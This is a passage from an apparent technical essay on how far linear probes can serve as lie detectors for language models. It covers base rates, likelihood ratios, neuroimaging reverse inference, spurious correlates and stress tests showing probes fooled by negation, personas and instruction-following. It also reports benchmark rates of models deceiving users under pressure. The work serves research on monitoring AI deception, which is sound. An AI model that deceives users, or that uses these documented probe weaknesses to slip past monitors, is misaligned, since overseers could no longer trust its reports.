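Raising the probe's sensitivity from 95% to 100% would only increase the likelihood ratio from 95 to 100. For rare concepts, nearly all of the improvement has to come from fewer false alarms.

The last column uses the "rule of three", the general form of the calculation that gave the earlier minimum of 59 negative cases for a limit of 5%. A researcher who runs n independent negative cases and sees no false alarms can be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below about 3 / n. A limit of 1 in 20,000 therefore requires about 60,000 cases, or about 95,000 if one of them produces a false alarm. The labels also have to be nearly perfect, because a probe that correctly fires on one unnoticed lie among 20,000 supposedly honest replies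 could appear to have a false-positive rate of 1 in 20,000.

The base rate is often harder to estimate than the error rates. *AgentDecept* gives a rough idea of how much it can differ between models. The benchmark put nine models under pressure in everyday office and shopping tasks, and another model judged whether their reports misled the user. The judging model rated 114 of 459 runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro as deceptive, 7 of 405 by GPT-6 Astra, and none of 472 by Claude Opus 5. If the detector above kept its error rates on all three, a firing would mean a 97% probability of deception for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 63% for GPT-6 Astra. For Claude Opus 5, the rule of three puts the base rate below about 0.6%, so the probability would be at most 38% and possibly far less. These base rates come from tasks designed to elicit deception, and they may be quite different in ordinary use.

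### Dretske's stricter condition

By the philosopher Fred Dretske's definition, none of these firings carries the information that the model lied, because none makes it certain. The definition, quoted in The Informational Turn's *Some Offhand Commentary on Fred Dretske's Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, requires that the probability of what the signal indicates be 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, and less than 1 given that knowledge alone. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, describes what a signal carries as the condition at its source on which the signal's properties lawfully depend.

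The certainty holds only while specific channel conditions stay fixed. A ringing doorbell carries the information that someone is pressing the button as long as the wiring is sound, but not if a short circuit could also ring the bell.

In the odds formula, the posterior probability is 1 only if the false-positive rate is exactly zero. A firing is then conclusive however rare the concept is. But a finite number of tests can't show that the rate is zero, since n tests without the concept and without a firing only put it below about 3 / n. One would also need a reason why false positives can't happen. The design of a linear probe doesn't rule them out, because the probe fires on any activation whose weighted sum is high enough, whatever produced it.

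Whether a firing meets Dretske's standard also depends on which channel conditions one holds fixed. Suppose a probe never fires wrongly when the model answers factual questions but often does when the model writes fiction. A firing meets the standard if the channel conditions include that the model is answering a factual question, but not if they include only that it is producing text. Anyone relying on the firing would have to know which conditions hold.

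In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's work, Suppes argues that requiring a probability of 1 is a mistake, though not one fatal to the general plan. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that other theorists ask only that a state raise the probability of what it carries information about, which is the first and weakest of the three standards above. Goldstein and Levinstein themselves suggest that if a probe can tell almost every time whether a cat is present, the activations likely represent the cat. Such a probe would fail Dretske's condition, and if cats were rare enough, most of its firings could be wrong.

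Certainty has the advantage of surviving a chain of inferences. If a firing guarantees that the activations mark a statement as false, and that guarantees that the model believes it is false, then the firing guarantees the belief. With probabilities, the conclusion becomes less certain at each step. If three steps each hold 95% of the time, independently of one another, all three hold together only 86% of the time. An auditor relies on such a chain when reasoning from a firing to a representation, then to a belief, and then to an intention to mislead. But no probe can be shown to provide certainty, so the auditor can't use that standard to choose between probes and can compare their likelihood ratios instead.

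### Why a high AUROC does not settle the matter

The likelihood ratio depends on the threshold, whereas the AUROC averages over all thresholds. Suppose two detectors both have an AUROC of 0.95. In the first, 90% of the cases with the concept score above every case without it, and the other 10% are scattered at random among the cases without it. In the second, 5% of the cases without the concept score above every case with it, and the rest score below them all. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the first detector catches at least 90% of the cases with the concept. The second catches none, because its highest scores all go to cases without the concept.

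The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* has an AUROC of 0.979, but it is unclear how much a firing raises the probability that the concept is present. Dividing the probe's detection rate of 56.8% by its false-alarm rate of 2% gives about 28, but this isn't a valid likelihood ratio because the detection rate is per trajectory and the false-alarm rate is per neutral turn.

Suppose an honest trajectory has ten turns, and each turn independently has a 2% chance of a false alarm. The probability that the probe fires on none of them is 0.98¹⁰, or 81.7%, so the false-positive rate per trajectory is 18.3%. The likelihood ratio is then 0.568 / 0.183, or about 3.1.

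| False alarms per neutral turn | Falsifying trajectories caught, of 37 | False alarms per ten-turn trajectory, if turns are independent | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 (18.9%) | 9.6% | 2.0 |
| 2% | 21 (56.8%) | 18.3% | 3.1 |
| 5% | 37 (100%) | 40.1% | 2.5 |

Longer trajectories make a firing even weaker evidence. The benchmark's agents took 16 turns on average, and over 16 turns the likelihood ratio at the 2% setting falls to about 2.1.

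However, the independence assumption is probably too pessimistic, judging by the AUROC. *AgentDecept* scores each trajectory by its highest token score, so its AUROC presumably compares whole trajectories. There were 37 trajectories with falsification and 295 without, which makes 10,915 pairs. An AUROC of 0.979 means that the honest trajectory scored higher in about 229 of them. At the 2% setting, the probe missed 16 of the falsifying trajectories. Any honest trajectory that made the probe fire scored higher than all 16, so it accounts for at least 16 of the 229 wrongly ordered pairs. Therefore, at most 14 honest trajectories can have made it fire, which is under 5% of the 295 and far below 18.3%.

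If that reading of the AUROC is right, the likelihood ratio at this setting is at least 12. That would mean either that the false alarms were concentrated in a few trajectories, or that the neutral turns used to set the threshold were more likely to cause alarms than the turns in the honest trajectories. About one trajectory in nine in the test set contained falsification, so a firing would be correct 28% of the time with a likelihood ratio of 3.1 and about 60% of the time with a ratio of 12. An operator could find out which ratio applies by counting the honest trajectories with at least one alarm.

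The counts also suggest that a higher score isn't always stronger evidence. Tightening the threshold from the 2% setting to the 1% setting halves the false alarms per turn but loses two thirds of the catches, so the remaining firings are weaker evidence on average. This could be chance, since there are only 37 positive trajectories, but it is a reason to measure the likelihood ratio at the threshold in use.

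### Repeated firings and second detectors

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of two detectors is correct only if their errors are independent, both among the cases with the concept and among those without it. If they are, two firings with a ratio of 95 each multiply the odds by 9,025. This raises the probability of a lie from a base rate of 1 in 1,000 to 90%, compared with 9% after one firing.

In general, the second firing contributes its own likelihood ratio given that the first has already occurred:

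P(second fires | first fired, concept present) / P(second fires | first fired, concept absent)

Suppose both detectors tend to fire on honest replies that discuss fraud. When the first fires wrongly, the second also fires half the time. When the model is lying and the first fires, the second still fires 95% of the time. The second firing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, and the two firings together multiply the odds by about 180 instead of 9,025. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the posterior probability that the model is lying is 15%.

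Adding detectors doesn't remove the errors they share. If one false alarm in ten comes from something that sets off every detector, at least 0.1% of honest replies will set off all of them. Their joint sensitivity can't exceed 95%, so their joint likelihood ratio can't exceed 950. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the posterior stays below 50% however many detectors agree.

Repeated firings of a single probe are especially likely to share errors. Running the same text again adds nothing, because the activations will be the same. Neighbouring tokens share much of their context, so an unrelated topic that triggers the probe on one token will often trigger it on the next. If false alarms cluster in this way, fewer long honest trajectories will contain one than the independence calculation suggests. The first alarm in a trajectory is then stronger evidence than that calculation implies, but a fifth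 adds very little.

The product can also understate the strength of the evidence when both detectors fire. This happens if one detector rarely fires on the negative cases where the other fires wrongly. To learn which situation applies, a researcher has to count how often both detectors fire on the same negative case, because this can't be calculated from their separate error rates.

### The same inference in brain imaging

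Neuroscientists had much the same argument about brain scans. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which researchers use as a sign of activity in a region. An experiment might show that a certain region becomes active when people process language. "Reverse inference" means inferring the mental process from activity in the region. *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) described an "epidemic" of this reasoning. In one study, rats showed more activity in the striatum, a region associated with reward, when suckling pups than when given cocaine, and the researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

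As a deduction, reverse inference is invalid. It doesn't follow that a process occurred from "if the process occurs, the region is active" and "the region is active". Poldrack pointed out that the inference can still give some information, and used Bayes' theorem to work out how much. His example was Broca's area, a region of the left frontal lobe known for its role in language. In a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons, the region was active in 166 of the 869 that concerned language and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not.

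Those figures give a sensitivity of 19.1%, a false-positive rate of 8.5% and a likelihood ratio of 2.3. If the prior probability of language processing is 50%, activity in the region raises it to 69%. Poldrack called this a relatively weak increase, following a convention that counts ratios from 1 to 3 as weak evidence, 3 to 10 as moderate and above 10 as strong. The ratio also depended on the size of the region. It was 4.5 for a cube 4 mm wide and 1.7 for a cube 40 mm wide.

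Assuming even odds makes the inference look better than it would in the database itself, where only 27% of the comparisons concerned language. Of the 365 comparisons that showed activity in Broca's area, 166 (45%) concerned language, so the activity was still slightly more likely to come from something else. By the same convention, a probe with a likelihood ratio of 95 provides strong evidence, but if the concept is present in only 1 in 1,000 cases, the probe's firings are usually wrong.

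According to Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, a 2011 article by Poldrack restated his criticism of reverse inference but called it potentially very useful for generating new hypotheses, especially when it rests on real data rather than an informal reading of the literature. The same year, Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists wrote to *The New York Times* to object to an article that had inferred people's love for their iPhones from activity in the insula. Parts of the insula are active in up to 20% of imaging studies. Activity in such a part would multiply the odds that a person has a particular feeling only about fivefold, even if that feeling activated it every time.

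A later dispute concerned the difference between showing that a brain region responds to something and showing what its activity indicates. In 2015, Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger used NeuroSynth, an automated database of imaging studies, to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain. They ranked possible explanations by a test statistic, the z-score. Tal Yarkoni, who created NeuroSynth, objected that a z-score measures how sure one can be that an association exists, not the probability of pain given activity. In a follow-up, *Still not selective*, he maintained that nothing about NeuroSynth supported the pair's main conclusions.

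In Poldrack's data, the difference between 19.1% and 8.5% has a z-score of about 8.5 if the comparisons are treated as independent, which is too large to attribute to chance. Yet the likelihood ratio is only 2.3. Similarly, a large test can show conclusively that a probe does better than chance even when its firings are only weak evidence that the concept is present.

The pain dispute also involved base rates. Calzavarini and Cevolani report that pain appears in 3.5% of the studies in NeuroSynth and memory in 16%, while NeuroSynth gives every term a prior probability of 50% by default. Suppose activity in a region has a likelihood ratio of 4 for pain. The posterior is then 80% with the default prior and 13% with a prior of 3.5%. Neither prior is obviously right, because how often neuroscientists study pain doesn't show how often people feel it. A researcher who takes the base rate of deception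 from a benchmark similarly assumes that deception is as common outside the benchmark as in it.

### Whether comparing likelihoods avoids the base rate

The philosopher Edouard Machery argued in a 2014 reply to Poldrack that reverse inference doesn't need base rates. He proposed comparing two specific hypotheses by how probable each makes the observed activity. If a brain region is active 60% of the time under one hypothesis and 10% of the time under the other, its activity favours the first, however common either process is. Other processes that may also activate the region don't affect the comparison.

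Del Pinal and Nathan (2013), in *There and Up Again*, describe an experiment that fits this pattern. Most people say they would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push someone off a footbridge to stop it. One hypothesis is that a moral rule against using people as means blocks the calculation of lives saved, and another is that negative emotion blocks it. In a 2001 study by Joshua Greene and colleagues, footbridge-like cases produced more activity in regions associated with negative emotion, and cases like diverting the trolley produced more in regions associated with working memory and cognitive control. Del Pinal and Nathan take this to favour the emotional hypothesis.

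The scans alone don't favour it by much, because the first hypothesis also allows for emotion as a side effect. Del Pinal and Nathan also cite evidence from outside the scanner. People whom researchers had put in a good mood were more willing to push, as were patients with brain damage that dulls emotion but spares abstract reasoning. These findings are unlikely to share the errors of a brain scan, so they add more support than a second scan of the same kind would.

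A comparison of likelihoods answers Royall's question about evidence, but philosophers disagree about whether it can also answer the question about belief. Gandenberger (2016), in *Why I Am Not a Likelihoodist*, argues that there is no good way to get from such comparisons to beliefs or actions without prior probabilities. Tokhadze (2022), in *Likelihoodism and Guidance for Belief*, replies that this criticism fails and that a broadly likelihoodist approach can guide comparative belief (how confident one should be in one hypothesis relative to another).

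For a detector that monitors a stream of replies, Gandenberger's position is more persuasive. At a likelihood ratio of 95 and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a firing favours "the model lied" over "the model was honest", but honesty is still ten times as probable. Anyone who ignores a known base rate will be wrong about most firings. Machery's approach suits a laboratory better, where an experimenter chooses the task, both hypotheses are plausible from the start, and there may be no population from which to take a base rate.

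The two sides are compatible because they address different conclusions. Poldrack showed that activity in an unselective region is poor grounds for believing that a process occurred, while Machery showed that the same activity can still tell two rival explanations apart. *From Brain Maps to Cognitive Ontologies* (Poldrack and Yarkoni, 2016) also allows narrower claims, such as that a pattern of activity during a reading task indicates that the person is decoding written words. Restricting the setting this way can raise the base rate and remove many of the other causes of the activity. In a 2025 talk, *Inference in Neuroimaging and the Problem of Cognitive Ontology*, Roskies argued that critics have been too hard on reverse inference and too easy on inference from process to region.

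A high posterior probability does not explain why the detector works. In *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind*, Weiskopf distinguishes predictive reverse inference, which needs only a reliable indicator, from functional reverse inference, which also requires that the brain activity carry out the process being inferred. Weiskopf notes that a neural signature of deception could be highly predictive, and useful in court, without tracking how the brain implements the intent to deceive. Bayes' theorem supports only predictive inference. An auditor could use it to conclude that a model probably lied, but not that the probe had found the representation the model used to lie.

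Machery's comparison also shows that "the concept is absent" covers many hypotheses, which a single false-positive rate hides. Suppose a probe fires on 95% of an agent's false reports, on 1% of its routine honest reports, and on 60% of honest reports that admit a failure. A firing favours a false report over a routine honest one by 95 to 1, but over an admitted failure by only 1.6 to 1. If admitted failures make up 2% of the honest reports, the overall false-positive rate is 2.2% and the likelihood ratio is 44. If they make up 20%, the false-positive rate is 12.8% and the likelihood ratio is 7. The likelihood ratio therefore depends on the mix of negative cases as well as on the probe. A comparison with a named rival avoids this problem, but it covers only the rivals somebody has thought to name. Yarkoni raised that objection in the pain dispute, where the main analysis had compared pain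 with just three other groups of terms.

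## Specificity: whether the detector responds to the concept or to something that accompanies it

A false-positive rate is an average over the negative cases somebody chose to test. It can be low because those cases lack the concept, or because they lack something else that usually comes with it.

Suppose researchers train a lie probe on a model's lies and its plain statements of fact. The model makes something up in every lie and recalls something in every statement of fact. A perfect detector of lying and a perfect detector of making things up would fire on exactly the same cases, so no score computed from this data could distinguish them. They would differ only when the model makes something up without lying, such as when it writes fiction at a user's request.

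Judged as a lie detector, a perfect detector of z* has these rates:

sensitivity = P(z* | z)

false-positive rate = P(z* | not z)

Suppose a lie detector also fires on all fiction, but on no other honest replies. On training data without fiction, its true-positive rate is 100% and its false-positive rate is 0%. If 5% of the honest replies in use are fiction, the false-positive rate is 5% and the likelihood ratio is at most 20. Testing the detector on more plain facts doesn't reveal this problem. If 60,000 plain facts produce no alarm, the false-positive rate on plain facts is probably below 1 in 20,000, but the rate on fiction is still unknown. A test shows that a detector is specific only relative to the kinds of negative case it includes.

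### Probes that never saw their concept

A probe can be good at detecting a concept without having been trained on a single example of it. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, showed this for 148 kinds of object, including dogs, cars and buildings, in the image-recognition network ResNet50. For each object, they trained an ordinary linear probe on 50 images that contained it and 50 that did not. They then collected 50 false positives, which were other images without the object on which the probe fired, and used them as the "positive" examples for a second probe.

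Both kinds of probe then classified the same held-out images, half of which contained the object. The ordinary probes were right 81% of the time on average, and the probes trained on false positives were right 74% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the second group's advantage over chance was about three quarters as large as the ordinary probes'.

The two probes for an object also pointed in similar directions, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The probes for sinks and toilets, which often share a room, had a similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues infer that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from spurious correlates, meaning features that help predict the object but are not part of it.

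The similarity figure is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because both probes in the published algorithm learn from the same ordinary negatives, which makes their directions more alike. Two difference-of-means probes with a shared negative group would have a cosine of about 0.5 even if their positives differed from that group only by sampling noise. Noise can't explain the 74% accuracy on new images, but the second probe's examples were selected using the first probe. If the first probe misclassified cows as horses, the second may have learned the shape of a large animal, which is closer to the concept than a pasture is.

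In a second test, the researchers replaced the background of each test image with a random image that did not contain the object. The ordinary probes' accuracy fell from 83% to 55%, barely better than guessing. Visualisations of the car probe showed roads and vegetation. Accuracy fell only from 63% to 59% for probes trained with outlines marking where the object was, but no method exceeded 61% on the altered images. The network itself may represent objects poorly when they appear in odd surroundings.

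These numbers do not transfer to language models. Photographs of horses usually include grass, but a researcher working with text can change "Paris is in France" to "Paris is in Japan" without changing any other word. The main comparison also covered only one layer of one network, with few training images per object. Still, for text as well as images, accuracy on new cases from the same collection does not show which of several coinciding properties a probe detects.

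Researchers could run the same experiment on a deception probe. They would collect honest replies that the probe flags as deceptive, train a second probe to separate these from other honest replies, and count how many lies the second probe flags. If the second probe flagged nearly as many as the first, the first probe's detection rate would be poor evidence that it responds to deception.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

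In language models, the best-known early case is the failure on negated sentences mentioned earlier. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt a truth probe that Azaria and Mitchell had published earlier that year. They trained the probe, a small neural network, on activations from the 33-billion-parameter model LLaMA 30b, using affirmative statements about subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. They left one subject out of training and tested the probe on it, then tested it on negated versions of the same statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half the negated statements were true.

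| Test statements | Last layer | Fourth-last layer | Eighth-last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts, affirmative | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Scientific facts, negated | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| The same, after training with some negations | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |
| Companies, affirmative | 72.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Companies, negated | 55.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| The same, after training with some negations | 56.7% | 62.9% | 59.6% |

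For the rows with extra training, the probe was also trained on the affirmative versions of the test statements and on negated statements from the other subject. Its training data therefore included both the facts and the word "not", but the probe was still right only 53% to 63% of the time.

A probe that ignored "not" would be wrong about a negated statement whenever it was right about the affirmative one, so its accuracy on negated scientific facts would be about 18%. The actual accuracy was 37% to 41%, which is higher but still poor, so the probe was probably using a mixture of cues. Marks and Tegmark suggest that one of these may be what they call "close association". Beijing and China are closely associated whether a sentence says that Beijing is in China or that it is not. Close association therefore tends to accompany truth in affirmative statements and falsehood in negated ones.

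Levinstein and Herrmann also tried contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses pairs of a statement and its negation, without truth labels. It trains a probe to give the two sentences probabilities that add up to one and lie far apart. The probes met these conditions well, but their accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and 50% is the lowest score possible under this method. Some of the probes met both conditions by giving every affirmative sentence a probability of 1 and every negated sentence a probability of 0.

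The same would be true of many other properties. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a shorter version of the paper, points out that the probability that a sentence is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is not, also equals one. This argument shows why coherence, one of the four standards for belief described earlier, cannot be the only standard.

### Replies to the negation result

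Later probes mostly overcame the problem with negation for simple statements. Marks and Tegmark found that truth probes generalised better when they were trained on statements together with their opposites, and also when the models were larger. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, probes trained only on number comparisons ("x is larger than y", "x is smaller than y") correctly classified over 95% of Spanish-to-English translations. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) introduces a classifier designed to handle negation and reports 94% accuracy on simple statements and 95% on more complex lies.

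In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) tested whether probes respond to the meaning of "not" or only to the presence of an extra word. They applied a version of CCS to pairs of harmful and safe sentences in 16 models, and in one condition replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". A probe that only registered an extra word in that position should do as well with "ttt" as with "not". Scores got worse in the models that had consistently separated harmful from safe sentences, which suggests that the meaning of "not" mattered. The sentences were labeled as harmful or safe, so the result doesn't show that these probes track truth.

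There is also a reason to expect language models to encode something like truth. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer model on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model first memorised individual facts. Over a longer period it learned to separate true from false statements along a linear direction, which improved its predictions of later text. But a signal of whether the surrounding text is reliable would improve prediction in such data, so the direction could track that reliability instead of the truth of each statement. The two would differ when an otherwise reliable text contains a mistake.

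Levinstein and Herrmann had expected that more negations in the training data would produce better probes. Their main worry was that truth on settled questions coincides with many other properties, such as being commonly believed. Separating truth from common belief requires true statements that most people reject, and people will often dispute the labels of those statements. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot distinguish truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

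### Why a perfectly encoded concept is not enough

A probe can use information other than the concept even when the activations encode the concept perfectly and nothing else could improve the probe's accuracy. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for max-margin probes, which choose the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. Logistic regression approaches the same direction if it trains for long enough on classes that a linear probe can separate.

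A small example shows how this happens. Let each activation consist of two numbers, the first for the concept and the second for an accompanying property. The training data contain four cases:

| Training case | Concept | Accompanying property | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Concept present | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Concept absent | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Concept absent | −3 | 1 | −2 |

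A probe that uses only the first number classifies all four cases correctly, and the nearest cases are at a distance of 1 from the boundary. If the probe adds the two numbers instead, every case is at a distance of 2 / √2, or 1.41. A max-margin probe therefore weights both numbers equally. It fires on a new case with values (−1, 2), where the concept is absent, and misses one with values (1, −2), where the concept is present.

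The accompanying property doesn't correlate with the concept in this data, since it is positive once in each class. For the probe to use it, the property only has to match the label in the cases nearest the boundary that a concept-only probe would draw. Adding two cases, (1, −1) with the concept and (−1, 1) without it, restores the concept-only direction. The second is a hard negative, a case without the concept that has the features that usually accompany it.

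The proof assumes that the concept and the accompanying property occupy separate coordinates. This makes the probe's task easier than it is in real activations, where the two are usually mixed together. The proof shows that the probe's weight on the accompanying property is not zero, but it could still be small. A difference-of-means probe would give that property no weight here, for the reason given earlier.

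The example also illustrates the earlier warning about removal experiments. Removing the probe's direction from the first case in the table turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), which erases the accompanying property along with the concept.

### What a control task rules out

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed the separate concern that a sufficiently flexible probe might learn a task by itself and use the activations only to identify the words. They studied part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control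 task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network was slightly more accurate on the real tags, but its accuracy was weaker evidence about the activations because it was better at memorising.

A control task can rule out memorising, but the probe may still be detecting a property that accompanies the target. Barez and colleagues, who still recommend the method, therefore go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the target property. A probe that detected close association instead of truth would do well on affirmative statements about cities and no better than chance on new statements with random labels. It would therefore have high selectivity as a truth probe, yet it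 would fail on sentences containing "not".

Pimentel and colleagues, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, criticise the method even for memorising. They object that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb in the real task but has only one tag in the control task. The best model for the control task therefore memorises, so the two tasks test different skills. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This made it the least selective method in the comparison, but it was the most selective in another of the paper's tests. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that success on random labels can come only from the probe, not from the representation.

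Researchers can design a control for one suspected property instead. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will recover the answer. Copying works more often for activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success but breaks any other. All 50 main probes beat this control, with average AUROC advantages of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. They must have used something besides position, though the control doesn't identify what.

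### Separating truth from likelihood and compliance

A truth probe may be responding to likelihood, because language models learn to predict text and true sentences are often more probable than false ones. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log of the probability the model gave it. The correlation was 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and 0.95 for affirmative translations from Spanish. For the negated versions it was −0.63 and −0.89, because the likely ending often makes a negated statement false, as when "France" completes "The city of Paris is not in".

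Likelihood probes were then trained on text that made no factual claims and ended in either the most likely or the 100th most likely token. They did well on the affirmative translations but worse than chance on some sets in which truth and likelihood were negatively correlated. The truth probes generalised much better, so they were detecting something more than likelihood.

Marks and Tegmark's intervention experiments show that causal tests, like accuracy tests, can fail to separate a concept from something that accompanies it. In the experiments described earlier, they pushed false statements along the likelihood direction as well as the truth direction. A score of 1 meant that the model then labeled false translations true as confidently as correct ones. A difference-of-means truth direction from affirmative and negated city statements scored 0.85 in the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.81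 in the 70-billion-parameter one. The likelihood direction scored 0.70 and 0.68. The two directions had similar effects because the test used affirmative translations, where truth and likelihood almost coincide.

The most recent tests of this kind show that current probes are still easy to mislead. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated eight earlier probes on 8,916 answers from three models. Each model answered either as the ordinary assistant or as a persona with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most of the probes seemed to work, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.94 in Llama 3.3 70B. But all of the false answers and none of the true ones followed a persona prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The study removed this cue by placing true and false answers after the same persona prompt.

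They also built three sets in which the false answer, rather than the true one, had a property that the probes were suspected of detecting. In the likelihood set, a scoring rule and a series of wrong answers made another wrong answer more likely than the right one. In the persona set, the model played someone who privately believed a falsehood. In the compliance set, a question such as "What is 7+6?" came with an instruction to answer in square brackets. The wrong answer, "[11]", followed the instruction, and the right answer, "(13)", did not. The table gives AUROCs for four of the earlier probes and for a new one. A value below 0.5 means the probe usually ranked the false answer higher.

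| What the probe learned from | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statements, affirmative and negated | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
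| Simple statements, plus questions that demanded a wrong answer | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The compliance results are the most striking. The first probe in the table ranked the wrong answer above the right one in about 90% of pairs, even though it was trained on both negated and affirmative statements, the remedy for the earlier failure. Its training data separated truth from close association but not from following instructions.

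The last row shows the probe von Klinski and colleagues propose. Its perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, because its training data included questions where the false answer was both the likely and the compliant one. Its 0.976 on the persona test is better evidence, because its training data contained no personas. In another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same persona prompt. The researchers take this as a sign of further confounding properties they haven't identified.

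Some of the failures depend on the choice of labels. Von Klinski and colleagues count a false statement as a lie if it contradicts what the assistant normally says, even when a user has asked the model to play a role. On the attitude reading, a probe that doesn't flag a lie when a model plays a flat-earther is correct. But a probe that scores "[11]" higher than "(13)" because of the brackets still fails, whichever labels are used.

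### Hard negatives and separate false-positive rates

One can run a lie-detecting probe on many kinds of honest text and see where it fires, without first asking which properties it might confuse with lying. *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector*, a 2024 blog post, did this with a Mistral-7B probe trained on facts and lies. The probe fired on lies that users had asked for, but also on invented answers to unanswerable questions, such as the ingredients of a "Grinmoss Potion".

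The probe also fired on fiction, correct code and correct arithmetic, and it tended to fire on negative answers. It was sensitive to trivial changes, reacting much more strongly to a program that printed "do as i say" than to one that printed "hello world", and more to a sum about invented "qubiots" than to the same sum about dollars. The post suggests that the probe may detect whenever the model is doing something other than recalling facts, much like z* in the opening example. Such a probe could still be useful under the weak hope that Cooney and colleagues describe, but its firing would not show that the model had lied.

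Hard negatives solved part of the problem. The researcher paired each lie in the training data with a fact and with a piece of fiction, and labelled the fiction as honest. A logistic regression probe trained on these pairs could detect lies without firing on fiction, but it still fired on reasoning. Training a probe on some kinds of hard negatives does not guarantee that it will stop firing on other kinds.

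The fix did not work for a difference-of-means probe. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues give a likely reason, based on their image experiments. If an accompanying feature appears in 99 of 100 positive examples, the one example without it hardly changes the average, but logistic regression can shift its boundary to fit that example.

A single pooled false-positive rate would hide most of these findings, as it did the admitted failures in the earlier example. Reporting a separate rate for each kind of negative exposes the problem and lets an operator calculate the overall rate for a different mix of cases, which the section on distribution shift discusses.

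To estimate a separate false-positive rate for each kind of negative, researchers need enough cases of each kind. If a probe raises no false alarms on 30 pieces of fiction, the rule of three only puts its false-positive rate on fiction below about 10%, however many other negatives the test includes. Researchers also have to decide which kinds to count. They can find candidates by collecting the negatives on which the probe fires and looking for what they share, as in the image experiment.

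### Whether any probe can be right about every sentence

*Truth is not a direction* (Jansma, 2026) argues that no choice of training data could make a truth probe perfect. Its example is the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the probe labels the sentence true, the sentence is false, because it misstates the probe's output. If the probe labels it false, the sentence is true. The probe is wrong in both cases. The argument applies to every probe, linear or not, as long as the language can name the probe and describe its outputs, as English can. It belongs to a family of proofs about self-reference called diagonal arguments, which includes the logician Alfred Tarski's proof that no sufficiently expressive language can contain a complete definition of its own truth.

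Jansma tried the argument on a small truth probe for Qwen3.5-4B. Trained on 120 sentences, the probe classified 94% of 36 new ones correctly, but its scores on diagonal sentences followed no clear pattern. It scored "This sentence is written in English" accurately, so self-reference alone was not the cause.

Allowing scores between 0 and 1 helps only with the simplest cases. If "This sentence is not true" has score x, it should also have score 1 − x, so x must be 1/2. But no score is consistent for "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5", because any score below 0.5 would make the sentence true and any other score would make it false.

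The argument is sound, but it hardly affects an inference that needs only low error rates. A real probe creates no paradox, because it gives some output and the sentence is then true or false. The probe gets each diagonal sentence wrong. If such sentences make up one in a million of the negative cases, they add at most one in a million to the false-positive rate, which is negligible for a detector whose false-positive rate is 1%.

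A false-positive rate of zero, which Dretske's standard requires, is still logically possible. A probe that never labels a diagonal sentence true will miss some true sentences, but it will have no false positives among the diagonal sentences. The argument therefore rules out only the combination of perfect sensitivity and perfect specificity.

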